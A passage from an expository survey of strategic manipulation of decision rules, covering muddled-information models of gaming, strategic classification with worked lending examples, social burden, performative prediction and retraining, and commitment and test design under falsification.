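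In the linear version, gaming ability must vary across agents, since otherwise the principal can subtract its effect, and it must not be negatively correlated with the natural action. Under these conditions, there is exactly one fixed point with a positive weight, and at that point the signal becomes less informative about η as stakes rise.

The informativeness of the signal depends on the stakes, m, multiplied by the standard deviation of gaming ability and divided by the standard deviation of natural actions. Doubling the stakes therefore reduces informativeness as much as doubling the spread in gaming ability or halving the spread in natural actions. A test that works well on a broad population may work poorly on a shortlist of similar candidates, even if those candidates game no more than anyone else.

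A positive correlation between the traits reduces the loss of information. Frankel and Kartik expect one in school testing, because children from richer families tend to be better prepared and have better access to coaching. If the correlation is 0.5 and m is 2, the fixed-point weight is still 0.5, but R² for η is 0.75 instead of 0.50. R² stays above 0.25, the square of the correlation, no matter how high the stakes are, because even a pure measure of gaming ability would carry some information about natural actions.

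When the correlation is negative, gaming can reverse what a signal indicates. Frankel and Kartik give the example of online sellers, where a seller willing to buy fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. Suppose the correlation is −0.8 and the platform ranks products by their ratings. The ratings have an R² for quality of 0.80 when mβ is 0.5, 0.10 when it is 1, and zero when it is 1.25. Above 1.25, the ratings become informative again, but a high rating is now evidence of a bad product. R² is back to 0.50 when mβ is 5. A platform that re-estimated its rule would stop rewarding high ratings, so this state could not be a fixed point with positive weight. A negative correlation can also produce several fixed points, in which case the stakes alone do not determine how much the principal learns.

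"Less information" here means that the principal's best linear prediction of η has a larger average error. If the traits are normally distributed, anyone who wants to know η would prefer the signal sent under weaker incentives, whatever decision they have to make.

The linear results in the table are not a limit on what a principal could learn. Ball points out that his version of the model has only one equilibrium in which agents and principal both follow linear rules, but it also has nonlinear equilibria. If gaming ability varies enough, the principal would be better off in one of the nonlinear equilibria. Ball regards these as unrealistic, and people do tend to use simple weights that they can explain.

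Frankel and Kartik show that a signal with a maximum can lose information even if everyone is equally good at gaming. If gaming adds 10 points to every student's score on an exam marked out of 100, the students who would otherwise have scored 92 and 97 both get 100, and the examiner can't tell them apart.

### More observers, less information

In a model with muddled information, a lender should care whether a landlord also looks at an applicant's credit score, though it usually has no reason to. Each additional observer gives the applicant another reason to raise her score, which makes the score less informative for everyone who already used it. Frankel and Kartik describe this as a new kind of *externality*, economists' term for a side effect on other people that those who cause it have no reason to consider.

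The linear formula also holds if manipulation costs everyone the same and agents differ in how much they value a better estimate. The gains from several observers then add up, so if one lender produces stakes of 1, two identical lenders produce stakes of 2 and ten produce stakes of 10. In the earlier table, the R² available to the first lender falls from 0.68 when it is alone to 0.50 with two lenders and 0.20 with ten, even though it has only adjusted its own weight to fit the data.

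Society may still be better off sharing scores with more lenders. Total R² across lenders rises from 0.68 with one lender to 1 with two and 2 with ten, because the added lenders had no information before. But borrowers spend more than eight times as much on gaming with ten lenders as with one. Whether wider access is worthwhile depends on how the new lenders' gains compare with that cost and the first lender's loss. Hiding the score from some lenders helps the others judge borrowers better, whereas the usual argument for privacy is that it protects the person being judged at the expense of those who judge.

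This effect should be large for American credit scores. Ball notes that FICO, the company behind the best-known score, has about 90% of the market, and that government-backed mortgages require its score. A borrower who raises it therefore benefits with many lenders at once. Ball also quotes Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's, who said in 2017 that scoring models "may not be telling us the same thing that they have historically" because people were working so hard on their scores. The remark fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, since the meaning of the scores would also have changed if all borrowers had raised them by similar amounts.

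In web search, the natural action is a site's true relevance to a query, and the signal is the text and other data the search engine reads from the site's pages. Gaming ability is the owner's skill at search engine optimisation, or their ability and willingness to pay for it. The stakes grow with the engine's audience, since a high ranking is worth more when more people see it. A search engine that attracts users by ranking pages well therefore gives site owners a stronger reason to manipulate the data it uses.

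*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* recounts that after some retailers manipulated Google's results, many retailers asked the company to reveal more about its algorithm, but Google revealed less. This dispute partly inspired the first version of Frankel and Kartik's model. Under the model, secrecy could help or hurt Google. It makes the ranking harder to manipulate, which lowers m. But if only large firms with expensive consultants can work out what the algorithm rewards, secrecy also widens the differences in gaming ability. Only the product of m and these differences matters, so Google would gain from secrecy if it hindered the best-equipped sites about as much as the others, and might lose if it mainly hindered the others.

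### Principals who want to know gaming ability

All of these losses are of information about the natural action, but a principal may want to know something else. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) points out that theory alone cannot settle whether recruiters should prefer signals with gaming or without it. A candidate may do well under pressure because she knows the tricks of a particular test, which are of no use to an employer. She may also do well because she works hard, is interested in the job, or learns quickly.

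Frankel and Kartik show that the linear formula also describes people who all find effort equally burdensome but differ in how much they achieve with it. An employee's output on a trial project is then her baseline talent plus the result of her effort, and γ measures how productive that effort is. An employer would not think of this trait as "gaming ability" and would probably be glad to learn about it. For an employer who wanted to know only γ, the signal would improve as the stakes rise, with the R² in the table going from 0.32 to 0.80.

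Many principals value both η and γ. For example, an employer might value them equally and use the fixed-point rule to predict their average. The variances are the same as before, and η and γ are again uncorrelated.

| Stakes (m) | R² for a principal who wants only η | R² for a principal who wants η and γ equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.85 |

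Without stakes, this employer learns everything about one of the traits it cares about and nothing about the other. When m is 2, the signal is exactly η + γ, which is twice the average the employer wants to know, so it can infer that average without error. At higher stakes, gaming ability begins to outweigh the natural action and the signal becomes less informative, though it is still much better than with no stakes. Raising the stakes of an exam can therefore make it less useful to a researcher who wants to know what pupils ordinarily understand, but more useful to a university that also cares how well they can prepare.

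This objection limits what the theory implies but doesn't affect its result about natural actions. Frankel and Kartik accept the point and treat the principal's interest in η as an assumption that fits some cases better than others. It fits fake reviews well, since a shopper gains nothing from a seller's skill at buying them. It is less clear whether it fits credit scores. Moving balances between cards doesn't make anyone richer, but a borrower who bothers to do it may also remember to pay her bills. A lender can find out only by checking whether scores predict repayment better or worse once borrowers have a reason to raise them. Reyes and colleagues made a similar comparison for a Brazilian school exam that became an admission test, and found that its scores predicted students' results at university better after the stakes rose.

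## Theory: classifiers facing people who change their features

The lender in the linear model estimates a number for every borrower, but many principals only have to decide yes or no, for example whether to grant a loan, admit a student or let an email past a spam filter. Computer scientists call a rule that makes such decisions a *classifier* and the facts it uses *features*. *Strategic classification* is the problem of choosing a classifier when agents will change their features in response to it.

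### The model and an example

*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) compares later work with an early version of the problem by Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in which a single player alters all the data at once and incurs a penalty equal to the square of the distance the data moves. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its usual form, in which each agent changes only their own features. The paper starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school that selected pupils on this basis would give parents a reason to buy cheap books they never read.

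The principal first publishes a classifier. Hardt and colleagues assume that it can't rely on keeping the classifier secret, because rules leak. Each agent then compares the value of being accepted with the lowest cost of changing its features enough to be accepted, and changes them if the value is greater. The principal sees the changed features, but its decision is correct only if it matches whether the agent was qualified before the change. All agents face the same costs, and the principal knows them.

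Suppose a lender's applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those who score above 0.5 would repay. A loan is worth 1 to each applicant. Raising a score costs 5 per unit, so nobody will raise theirs by more than 0.2.

| Cutoff | Original scores of those who get a loan | Applicants misclassified | Average cost of reaching the cutoff for those who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Above 0.3 | 20% | 0 |
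| 0.6 | Above 0.4 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | Above 0.5 | 0% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | Above 0.6 | 10% | 0.45 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, everyone who starts between 0.3 and 0.5 moves up to it, and the lender makes bad loans to a fifth of all applicants. With a cutoff of 0.7, only those who start above 0.5 find it worthwhile to reach the cutoff, so the lender makes no mistakes. Everyone who started between 0.5 and 0.7 now scores exactly 0.7, so the lender can't tell them apart. That would matter if it were setting interest rates, but for a yes-or-no decision it only needs to know that they will all repay.

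This success depends on good applicants being willing to game the rule. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) notes that manipulation harms the principal only when unqualified agents do it, because accepting a qualified agent is the right decision even if that agent gamed the rule. If only the bad risks gamed it, perhaps because honest applicants refused to, the lender would misclassify 20% of applicants at every cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7, and more at any other.

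Hardt and colleagues prove that a principal can learn a nearly optimal classifier from examples when costs are *separable*, meaning that the cost of a move is an amount set by the new position minus an amount set by the old one, or zero if the difference is negative. Buying books fits this definition, since going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. With separable costs, every agent who moves can choose the same least costly accepted position. The amount set by that position determines who gets in, so the principal only has to choose a single number, as in the example.

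Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard when the costs of changing features can take any form. This means that no fast method works in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows, under a similar assumption, that no fast method can always find even a locally optimal classifier. Both results concern worst cases and reveal little about how hard typical ones are. In a test with simulated gaming on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the classifier built by Hardt and colleagues beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were far from the true ones.

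### The burden on qualified agents

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines *social burden* as the average cost that qualified agents would have to incur to be accepted, whether or not they would choose to do so. The last column of the table shows this burden. The paper proves that a principal who becomes more accurate by guarding against gaming also increases the social burden. The result holds when costs are *outcome monotonic*, meaning that agents incur costs only for moves to features that make a good outcome more likely, and the costs are higher for larger improvements.

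In the example, the same gain in accuracy adds more to the burden as the cutoff rises. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6 removes half of the lender's errors and adds 0.05 to the burden. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 removes the other half and adds 0.15. A lender that cared about its good customers might therefore choose a cutoff between 0.5 and 0.7. Milli and colleagues recommend such compromises for disaster relief, where the people who most need help may find it very hard to change their features, but false claims use up scarce resources. They also suggest raising a cutoff gradually when agents need time to learn how to game it. For example, self-published romance authors used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

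Social burden leaves out what unqualified agents spend. Total spending by all applicants is the same at each cutoff in the table, because a fifth of them always change their features and they spend 0.5 each on average. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 shifts that spending from bad risks to good ones. Whether this is a social loss depends on how much we care about spending by people who were trying to get loans they wouldn't repay.

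Milli and colleagues also examined 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. If raising a score by a point is equally hard for everyone, a lender that raises its cutoff to guard against gaming adds more to the burden on creditworthy Black borrowers than on creditworthy white borrowers. The researchers used real scores and repayment records but assumed how hard it is to raise a score, so their study is better evidence for the direction of this effect than for its size.

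### Unequal costs

Suppose half the applicants can't raise their scores, and the lender doesn't know which half. With a cutoff of 0.5, it makes bad loans to the 10% of applicants who start between 0.3 and 0.5 and can raise their scores. With a cutoff of 0.7, it makes no bad loans but rejects the 10% who start between 0.5 and 0.7 and can't raise their scores. Between these cutoffs, the lender loses one good loan for every bad loan it avoids, so its error rate stays at 10%. No other cutoff does better. As in the two-trait model, the lender can't correct for gaming because it doesn't know who is good at it.

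*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies a principal who must apply one rule to two groups with different costs of changing their features. It proves that, under any sensible rule, the only mistakes are accepting unqualified members of the low-cost group and rejecting qualified members of the high-cost group. This also holds for classifiers with many features if costs are linear.

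The shape of the cost function can determine which group's errors the principal prefers. Hu and colleagues consider two groups of equal size with evenly spread features and proportional costs. If each further point costs the same, as in the example, all cutoffs in the range are equally accurate. If each further point costs more than the last, the highest cutoff is the most accurate, and all the errors are rejections of qualified people in the high-cost group. If each further point costs less, the lowest cutoff is the most accurate, and all the errors favour the low-cost group.

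Subsidising the high-cost group can leave everyone except the principal worse off. Suppose the second half of the applicants can now raise their scores, at a cost of 10 per unit, and the lender would slightly rather accept a bad applicant than reject a good one. The lender sets the cutoff at 0.6, which every good applicant can reach. If the lender then pays half of the second group's costs, everyone pays 5 per unit and can raise their score by up to 0.2. The lender raises the cutoff to 0.7 and classifies everyone correctly. The average burden on good applicants rises from 0.05 to 0.20 in the first group, and from 0.10 to 0.20 in the subsidised group. The lender gains if the subsidy costs less than its earlier mistakes did. Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist. In many of them, the principal and both groups would prefer that nobody could manipulate scores.

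Before the subsidy, the lender accepted every good applicant from both groups, so it met a common fairness standard of equal acceptance rates among qualified people. But good applicants in the second group paid twice as much on average. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) makes the general point that equal acceptance rates among the qualified do not guarantee similar burdens.

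### When the principal does not know the costs

A lender rarely knows how hard it is for each applicant to game its criteria. Dong and colleagues assume that this difficulty varies between agents and that the principal can't observe it or the agents' original features. Agents arrive one at a time. For each one, the principal announces a linear classifier, sees the agent's features after any changes, and then learns whether the agent was qualified. Only unqualified agents manipulate their features, and they want as high a score as possible. This assumption suits spam filtering, where ordinary senders shouldn't have to rewrite their emails.

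Dong and colleagues prove that the principal's average loss approaches that of the best single classifier it could have used throughout, given how agents would have responded to that classifier. The proof requires the cost of a change to depend only on the difference between the old and new features, to be positive for every change, and to be convex. Doubling a change must also more than double its cost. Squared distance meets these conditions, but a flat cost of 5 per unit does not, because an agent who gained more than 5 from each unit would keep changing their features without limit. The guarantee is only relative to the best fixed classifier, which may make many errors when qualified agents don't change their features.

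*Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) instead counts the principal's mistakes. The principal has a finite list of candidate classifiers, one of which would never make a mistake. Each agent can change their features by any amount up to a personal limit that the principal doesn't know. If the principal sees the agent's original features before choosing a classifier and the altered features afterwards, it can eliminate half of the remaining candidates after each mistake. With 1,000 candidates, it makes at most about ten mistakes. A teacher who knows how pupils perform in class before setting a take-home essay is in roughly this position.

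This result requires that an agent who can make a long move can also make every shorter one. The principal can then learn from an agent's response something about how they would have responded to many other classifiers. Without this condition, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of candidate classifiers, even if the principal sees both the original and the altered features. Trying the candidates one at a time and dropping each after its first mistake would do about as well.

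The principal's own choices may also change the cost of manipulation. Hu and colleagues note that the high stakes of the SAT, an American college admission test, helped create a test preparation industry, which presumably makes gaming easier for later applicants. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models a firm that chooses a classifier twice. The firm knows that its first choice will affect the cost of manipulation in the second round, but when making that choice it doesn't know by how much.

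### How many examples the principal needs

A principal that knows which moves are possible still has to learn from a limited number of cases. Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a set of classifiers by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the set can label in every possible combination. Cutoffs on a single score have a VC dimension of 1, because any one applicant can be accepted or rejected by choosing a different cutoff, but no cutoff accepts the lower of two scores and rejects the higher. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. If the dimension is infinite, no number of examples guarantees a good classifier.

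*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) proves that gaming makes learning only slightly harder if each agent can reach at most k other sets of features. When the principal knows which moves are possible, the number of examples it needs grows by a factor of about log k at most. Allowing agents to reach 1,000 other sets of features instead of 10 roughly triples this factor. Learning can be much harder when agents arrive one at a time, in the worst possible order, and the principal must choose a classifier before seeing anything about each one. The number of mistakes can then grow in proportion to k.

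This result does not apply to a continuous score, where an agent can reach infinitely many positions. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) constructs a set of classifiers on a single score that has a VC dimension of 1 but becomes impossible to learn once agents can move any fixed distance, however small. In a simple version of the construction, each classifier accepts a few isolated scores and no two classifiers accept the same score, so one accepted example identifies the classifier. Once agents can move, a classifier that accepts an isolated score also accepts everyone near it. Different classifiers then accept many of the same agents, and together they can produce every possible pattern of acceptances, so a single example does little to narrow down the classifier.

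No lender would use classifiers like these, and Filmus and colleagues also show that ordinary ones remain learnable. Their theorem applies to any set of classifiers that can be described by a fixed formula using arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms, provided another such formula can describe the possible moves. This covers linear scores, many decision trees and common kinds of neural networks, along with the usual distance measures. The theorem guarantees that a finite number of examples is enough, though that number may be large.

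Some limit on manipulation is still necessary. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) points out that if every agent could imitate every other, a principal that accepted even one agent would have to accept them all.

### When gaming becomes improvement

The results so far assume that changing features doesn't make an agent more qualified. Suppose instead that applicants raise their scores by paying off debts, and that anyone who reaches 0.5 this way will repay. The lender can then keep the cutoff at 0.5 and make no mistakes. Applicants who start between 0.3 and 0.5 improve enough to repay, and those who were already good don't have to change anything. A cutoff of 0.7 would also produce no mistakes, but applicants who start between 0.3 and 0.5 would no longer find it worthwhile to improve, and some who were already good would have to raise their scores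 unnecessarily.

Improvement also makes caution less risky. A lender unsure of the exact boundary can set the cutoff up to 0.2 too high without making a mistake, whereas without improvement only a cutoff of exactly 0.7 avoids all errors. But improvement does not always make learning easier. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) proves that a condition guaranteeing learnability under gaming does not guarantee it under improvement, though it gives an example where the error is much lower with improvement.

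Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an evaluator can get agents to improve instead of gaming the evaluation. In their example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework, and students can study, cheat on the test, or copy their homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. If only the test counts, students cheat. If both count equally, students study, because an hour of studying adds 2 points to their average and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Homework is as easy to fake as the test, but counting it still helps the teacher because studying raises both marks.

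Whether the teacher can get students to study depends on how quickly they could earn the same marks another way. Matching an hour of studying takes 40 minutes of cheating plus 40 minutes of copying, which is more than an hour, so some weighting of the two marks makes studying the best choice. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the two together would take only 48 minutes, and no weighting would work. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule that rewards higher marks can produce a given pattern of effort, a simple weighted sum can too. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this approach to pass-or-fail decisions and to agents who don't fully understand the classifier or which features affect which others.

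A badly designed rule can make agents less qualified. An abstract example from Miller and colleagues can be applied to the employer who scores only open-source contributions. Suppose that practice raises skill and skill raises contributions. Raising practice by p and contributions by z costs an applicant (p² − pz + 1.25z²)/2, and each extra contribution is worth 1. The middle term lowers the cost of raising both together. The applicant's best choice is to raise contributions by 1 and practice by 0.5, so skill also rises by 0.5. If practice and contributions take up the same free evenings, the middle term becomes +pz. The applicant then raises contributions by 1 and cuts practice by 0.5, so skill falls by 0.5.

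*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) recommends using features that cause the outcome. The principal can then remain accurate after agents respond, and its interests are better aligned with theirs. But the principal first has to know which features are causal. This is why a general method for inducing improvement would also reveal causes, as Miller and colleagues prove. To test whether one variable causes another, we could ask the method for a rule that raises the second when agents can change only the first. If the first does not cause the second, no such rule exists.

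Other results in this field also depend on knowing what causes what. Miller and colleagues prove that this knowledge is needed to construct the outcome monotonic costs that Milli and colleagues assume. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* proves that a principal can learn a good classifier when agents improve, but assumes the principal already knows how likely an agent with any given features is to be qualified, even after the agent has changed those features. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the principal knows how each kind of effort affects each feature. A teacher may know this fairly well, but a lender with thousands of indicators from phone data probably doesn't.

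### Retraining

A principal that can't predict how agents will respond may fit a new rule whenever the old one stops working. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study when this refitting converges. Their theory covers any prediction that changes the data it is about. Examples include strategic classification and a bank's prediction that a borrower will default, which leads the bank to charge a high interest rate and so makes default more likely. They call a rule *performatively stable* if refitting it to the data it produces leaves it unchanged.

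Their main theorem depends on three quantities. *Sensitivity* measures how far the data can shift when the rule changes by one unit. *Smoothness* limits how quickly the slope of the principal's loss can change as the data or the rule change. *Strong convexity* measures how sharply the loss rises as the rule moves away from the best one. If

ρ = sensitivity × smoothness ÷ strong convexity

is less than 1, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable rule. The distance to that rule shrinks at least to a fraction ρ of its previous value each time, so if ρ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce it about a thousandfold. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions fails. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds that even when they all hold, retraining only approaches the stable rule, so in practice the principal stops once the updates become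 small enough.

The same kind of ratio explains why retraining converged in the linear credit score model at low stakes but not at high stakes. Near the fixed point, each round of retraining multiplies an error in the lender's weight by about 0.64 when m is 1, by 1 when m is 2, and by 1.6 when m is 10.

Retraining can also settle on a poor rule. Suppose the lender in the first example begins with a cutoff of 0.50, sees the repayment record of every applicant, and adjusts the cutoff to the nearest hundredth. Everyone who moved up to 0.50 defaults, so the lender raises the cutoff to 0.51. Most of those who move up to 0.51 default too, so it keeps raising the cutoff until 0.60, where half of the applicants at the cutoff repay and the lender sees no reason in the data to go higher. The lender still misclassifies 10% of applicants, although a cutoff of 0.70 would eliminate its errors. Perdomo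 and colleagues prove that stable rules are close to the best rule when the data change little in response to the rule and the loss is strongly convex, but a count of errors is not strongly convex.

Predictions can also cause sudden jumps in the data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of doctors who treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. With such a threshold, there may be no stable prediction, as in this medical version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues. Suppose every untreated patient falls ill, treatment always works, and doctors treat everyone if the predicted risk is at least 50%. If the model predicts 100%, doctors treat everyone and nobody falls ill. The retrained model predicts 0%, so doctors treat nobody and everyone falls ill, and the next model predicts 100% again.

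Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the principal choose at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the data that the mixture produces. In the medical example, flipping a coin between predictions of 50% and 49% is nearly stable, because its average squared error is within about 0.005 of the best single model's. Their method finds a mixture as close to stable as the principal wants for any convex loss, however agents respond. Each extra decimal place of accuracy adds a roughly fixed number of model releases, whereas earlier methods multiplied the number. Needing fewer releases matters to companies such as social media platforms, which may be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

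If ρ is at most 1, the principal can average the models in the mixture to get a single stable one. Farina and Perdomo report that Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard when ρ is well above 1, so there is probably no fast method that always works.

Stability does not imply good outcomes. In the medical example, the coin flip makes the model predict 49% half the time, and everyone then falls ill. If the model always predicted 50%, its squared error would be slightly lower and nobody would fall ill, but that prediction is not stable. A principal that retrained the model on the resulting data would see only healthy patients, lower the prediction to 0%, and stop the treatment that was keeping them healthy.

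## Theory: decision rules that anticipate manipulation

Retraining takes the agents' current behaviour as given. A principal that understands how agents respond can instead compare the results of every rule it might adopt, choose the best one in advance, and keep to it. Economists call the power to do this *commitment*, and the chosen rule is the *commitment rule*. In the linear credit score model, the commitment rule gives the score less weight than the fixed-point rule does, and less than the lender's own data would justify.

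### Underweighting the signal

Frankel and Kartik measure the principal's loss as the average squared difference between its estimate and the agent's natural action, and split this loss into two parts. *Information loss* is the error that would remain if the principal made the best possible use of the signals. *Misallocation* is the extra error from using them in any other way. The fixed-point rule has no misallocation, because it is the best response to the data it generates, but it has information loss, because agents game the signal.

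Suppose m is 1, and natural actions and gaming ability are uncorrelated, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An agent then sends the signal η + βγ, and the principal's estimate is βη + β²γ. The average squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the cost of responding too little to real differences between agents. The second is the cost of gaming.

| Weight on the signal (β) | Information loss | Misallocation | Total loss |
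|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (signal ignored) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (commitment rule) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 (fixed-point rule) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 (naive rule) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |

Starting from the fixed point, cutting the weight by 0.01 reduces information loss by 0.0064 and adds 0.0004 of misallocation. Cutting it by 0.02 reduces information loss by 0.0128 and adds 0.0015 of misallocation. The reduction in information loss is roughly proportional to the cut, while the added misallocation grows with the square of the cut, so a small enough cut always helps. Frankel and Kartik describe this as a first-order benefit at a second-order cost. If the cut is large enough, the added misallocation exceeds the reduction in information loss. The best weight in this example is 0.59.

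The fixed-point weight solves β³ = 1 − β, and the commitment weight solves 2β³ = 1 − β. A higher weight harms the principal because its estimates respond more to existing gaming and because agents game more. In this model the two harms are equally large at the margin. The commitment equation has the factor of 2 because a principal that plans ahead counts both harms, while one that takes behaviour as given counts only the first.

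When the traits are uncorrelated, commitment reduces the total loss only modestly, by 9% when m is 1, 8% when m is 2, and 4% when m is 10. Frankel and Kartik show that in this case the commitment weight is at least about 79% of the fixed-point weight.

Commitment can matter much more when worse types are better at gaming. Suppose the correlation between product quality and a seller's gaming ability is −0.8, and m is 0.5. Fake reviews narrow the visible gap between good and bad products, so a platform that keeps re-estimating its rule gives each point of difference more weight, which encourages more fake reviews. The platform ends up with a weight of 1.27 and a loss of 0.375, while the commitment rule has a weight of 0.89 and a loss of 0.239. Frankel and Kartik find that in extreme cases the fixed-point rule is hardly better than ignoring the signal, while the commitment rule is nearly perfect.

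When a decision rule uses several features, the same reasoning suggests reducing the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. Frankel and Kartik give the example of credit scores. If the length of a borrower's credit history is harder to change than the share of available credit she uses, the score should rely relatively more on the length of her history and less on the share of credit used.

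### The temptation to adjust

A principal that adopts the weight of 0.59 soon has a reason to change it. Agents game less under this rule, so the signal becomes more informative. Fitting a line to the new data would then give a weight of 0.74. Switching to this weight after agents had already acted would reduce the principal's loss from 0.289 to 0.258.

Agents who expect the change will game more from the start. If the principal follows the analyst's advice every time, its weight goes from 0.59 to 0.74, then to 0.65, and settles at 0.68, where the loss is 0.318. Each adjustment looks like an improvement given the data available at the time, but together they leave the principal worse off than if it had done nothing. The commitment rule is therefore hard to defend inside an organisation, because anyone who checks it against the evidence will find that it underuses the signal.

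### Principals who see less

A decision maker can resist this temptation by not seeing the underlying features. In Ball's model, an intermediary such as a credit-scoring company observes several features of each applicant and combines them into a score, using a rule it announces in advance. The lender sees only the score and may use it however it likes. Ball assumes that the intermediary wants the lender's decisions to be accurate, which is plausible for a company that earns more when the scores it sells are more useful.

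Suppose an applicant's creditworthiness is the sum of two independent parts, each with a variance of 1. The first part appears in a feature that applicants can manipulate, and their stakes and gaming abilities are the same as in the last example. The second part appears in a feature that nobody can manipulate.

| Arrangement | Weight on manipulable feature | Weight on other feature | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
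| Lender sees both features | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.318 |
| Lender sees only the score | 0.62 | 1.08 | 0.299 |
| Lender commits to a rule | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.289 |

The intermediary can't use the weights in the last row. If it did, the lender would find that each extra point of score went with 1.08 extra points of creditworthiness, and would scale up the scores by 8%. That would raise the weight on the manipulable feature to 0.64, and applicants would game it more. The intermediary therefore gives extra weight to the feature that nobody can game, so that the lender does best by using the score unscaled.

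Even if the lender knows that the score underweights the manipulable feature, it can't undo the underweighting, because it can't tell from the score alone which feature made an applicant's score high. If it could see both features, it would raise the weight on the manipulable one to 0.72. In this example, the intermediary provides about two-thirds of the benefit of full commitment.

Ball proves that a well-designed score beats showing the lender every feature in all but special cases. The score must combine at least two features, because the lender could infer a single feature from the score. Under an extra assumption about correlations, he also finds that the scoring company should underweight a feature more when people differ more in their ability to game it. The results can also apply to competing lenders, since Ball's lender can represent a whole market that relies on one score. However,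 the scoring company has to resist re-estimating its rule, and lenders must not get the features from another source.

*Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) shows how a principal can learn more from a deliberately vague report. In the paper's example, head office must decide whether to close a branch. Two-thirds of branches are viable, and only the manager knows whether hers is. She also decides whether to buy new equipment, which makes sense only if the branch is viable. Making the right equipment decision is worth 1 to her, and keeping the branch open is worth 2.

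If head office sees the investment decision, it learns nothing from it about whether the branch is viable. If investment were a sign of viability, the manager of a failing branch would invest too, because she values keeping the branch open more than making the right investment. Head office therefore keeps every branch open, which is the right decision two-thirds of the time.

Now suppose a middle manager sees the investment decision and reports to head office. He always reports "fine" if the branch invested. If it didn't, he reports "bad" half the time and "fine" otherwise. If the manager of a failing branch doesn't invest, she gets the 1 for a correct investment decision and has an even chance of the 2 for staying open, so she expects a total of 2. Investing would also give her 2, because the branch would certainly stay open, so she has no reason to pretend. Head office closes the branches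 with "bad" reports, which are half of the failing ones, and is right five times out of six.

If the middle manager reported "bad" 60% of the time, the manager of a failing branch would expect only 1.8 from not investing, and would invest to hide the problem. The reports must be just vague enough to make honesty worthwhile. Whitmeyer proves that the right kind of vagueness is as good as full commitment whenever the principal has only two actions, such as approving or rejecting a loan, and cares about the agent's signal only for the information in it. Setting an interest rate does not meet the two-action condition. The method also needs a neutral go-between, and it fails if head office can check the equipment itself.

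### Stricter standards

In the basic strategic classification example, applicants with scores above 0.5 would repay. The lender eliminated its mistakes by raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7, because only good applicants found it worthwhile to inflate their scores to 0.7. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, show that the best tests rely on this kind of productive falsification. The principal sets a standard above the one it cares about, and qualified agents falsify their results to meet it.

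Sometimes the principal can't raise the standard far enough. Suppose raising a score costs 1.6 per unit instead of 5, and the highest possible score is 1. Even with a cutoff of 1, everyone who starts above 0.375 finds it worthwhile to reach it, so the lender makes bad loans to 12.5% of applicants. Perez-Richet and Skreta propose giving some unqualified agents a chance of approval even if they don't falsify their scores, so that they have less to gain from falsifying.

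For example, the lender could approve everyone with a score of 1, 20% of those who score from 0.5 to just below 1, and a share of those below 0.5 that falls steadily to zero at 0.375. An applicant at 0.45 then has a 12% chance of a loan if she does nothing. Reaching a score of 1 would cost her 0.88 and get her a loan worth 1, a net gain of 0.12, so falsifying her score is no better than doing nothing. Good applicants still raise their scores to 1, and only 1.25% of applicants receive bad loans.

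This accuracy requires good applicants to spend an average of 0.40 each on reaching the top score. In an earlier version of the paper, Skreta and Perez note that the best test for the principal may involve large falsification costs and harm society overall. The alternative is a rule under which nobody gains by falsifying, and *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) notes that such rules do not burden agents. In this example, the most accurate rule of that kind raises the chance of approval steadily from 0% at a score of about 0.19 to 100% at about 0.81. It misclassifies 15.6% of applicants, more than the cutoff of 1 does, but nobody spends anything on falsification.

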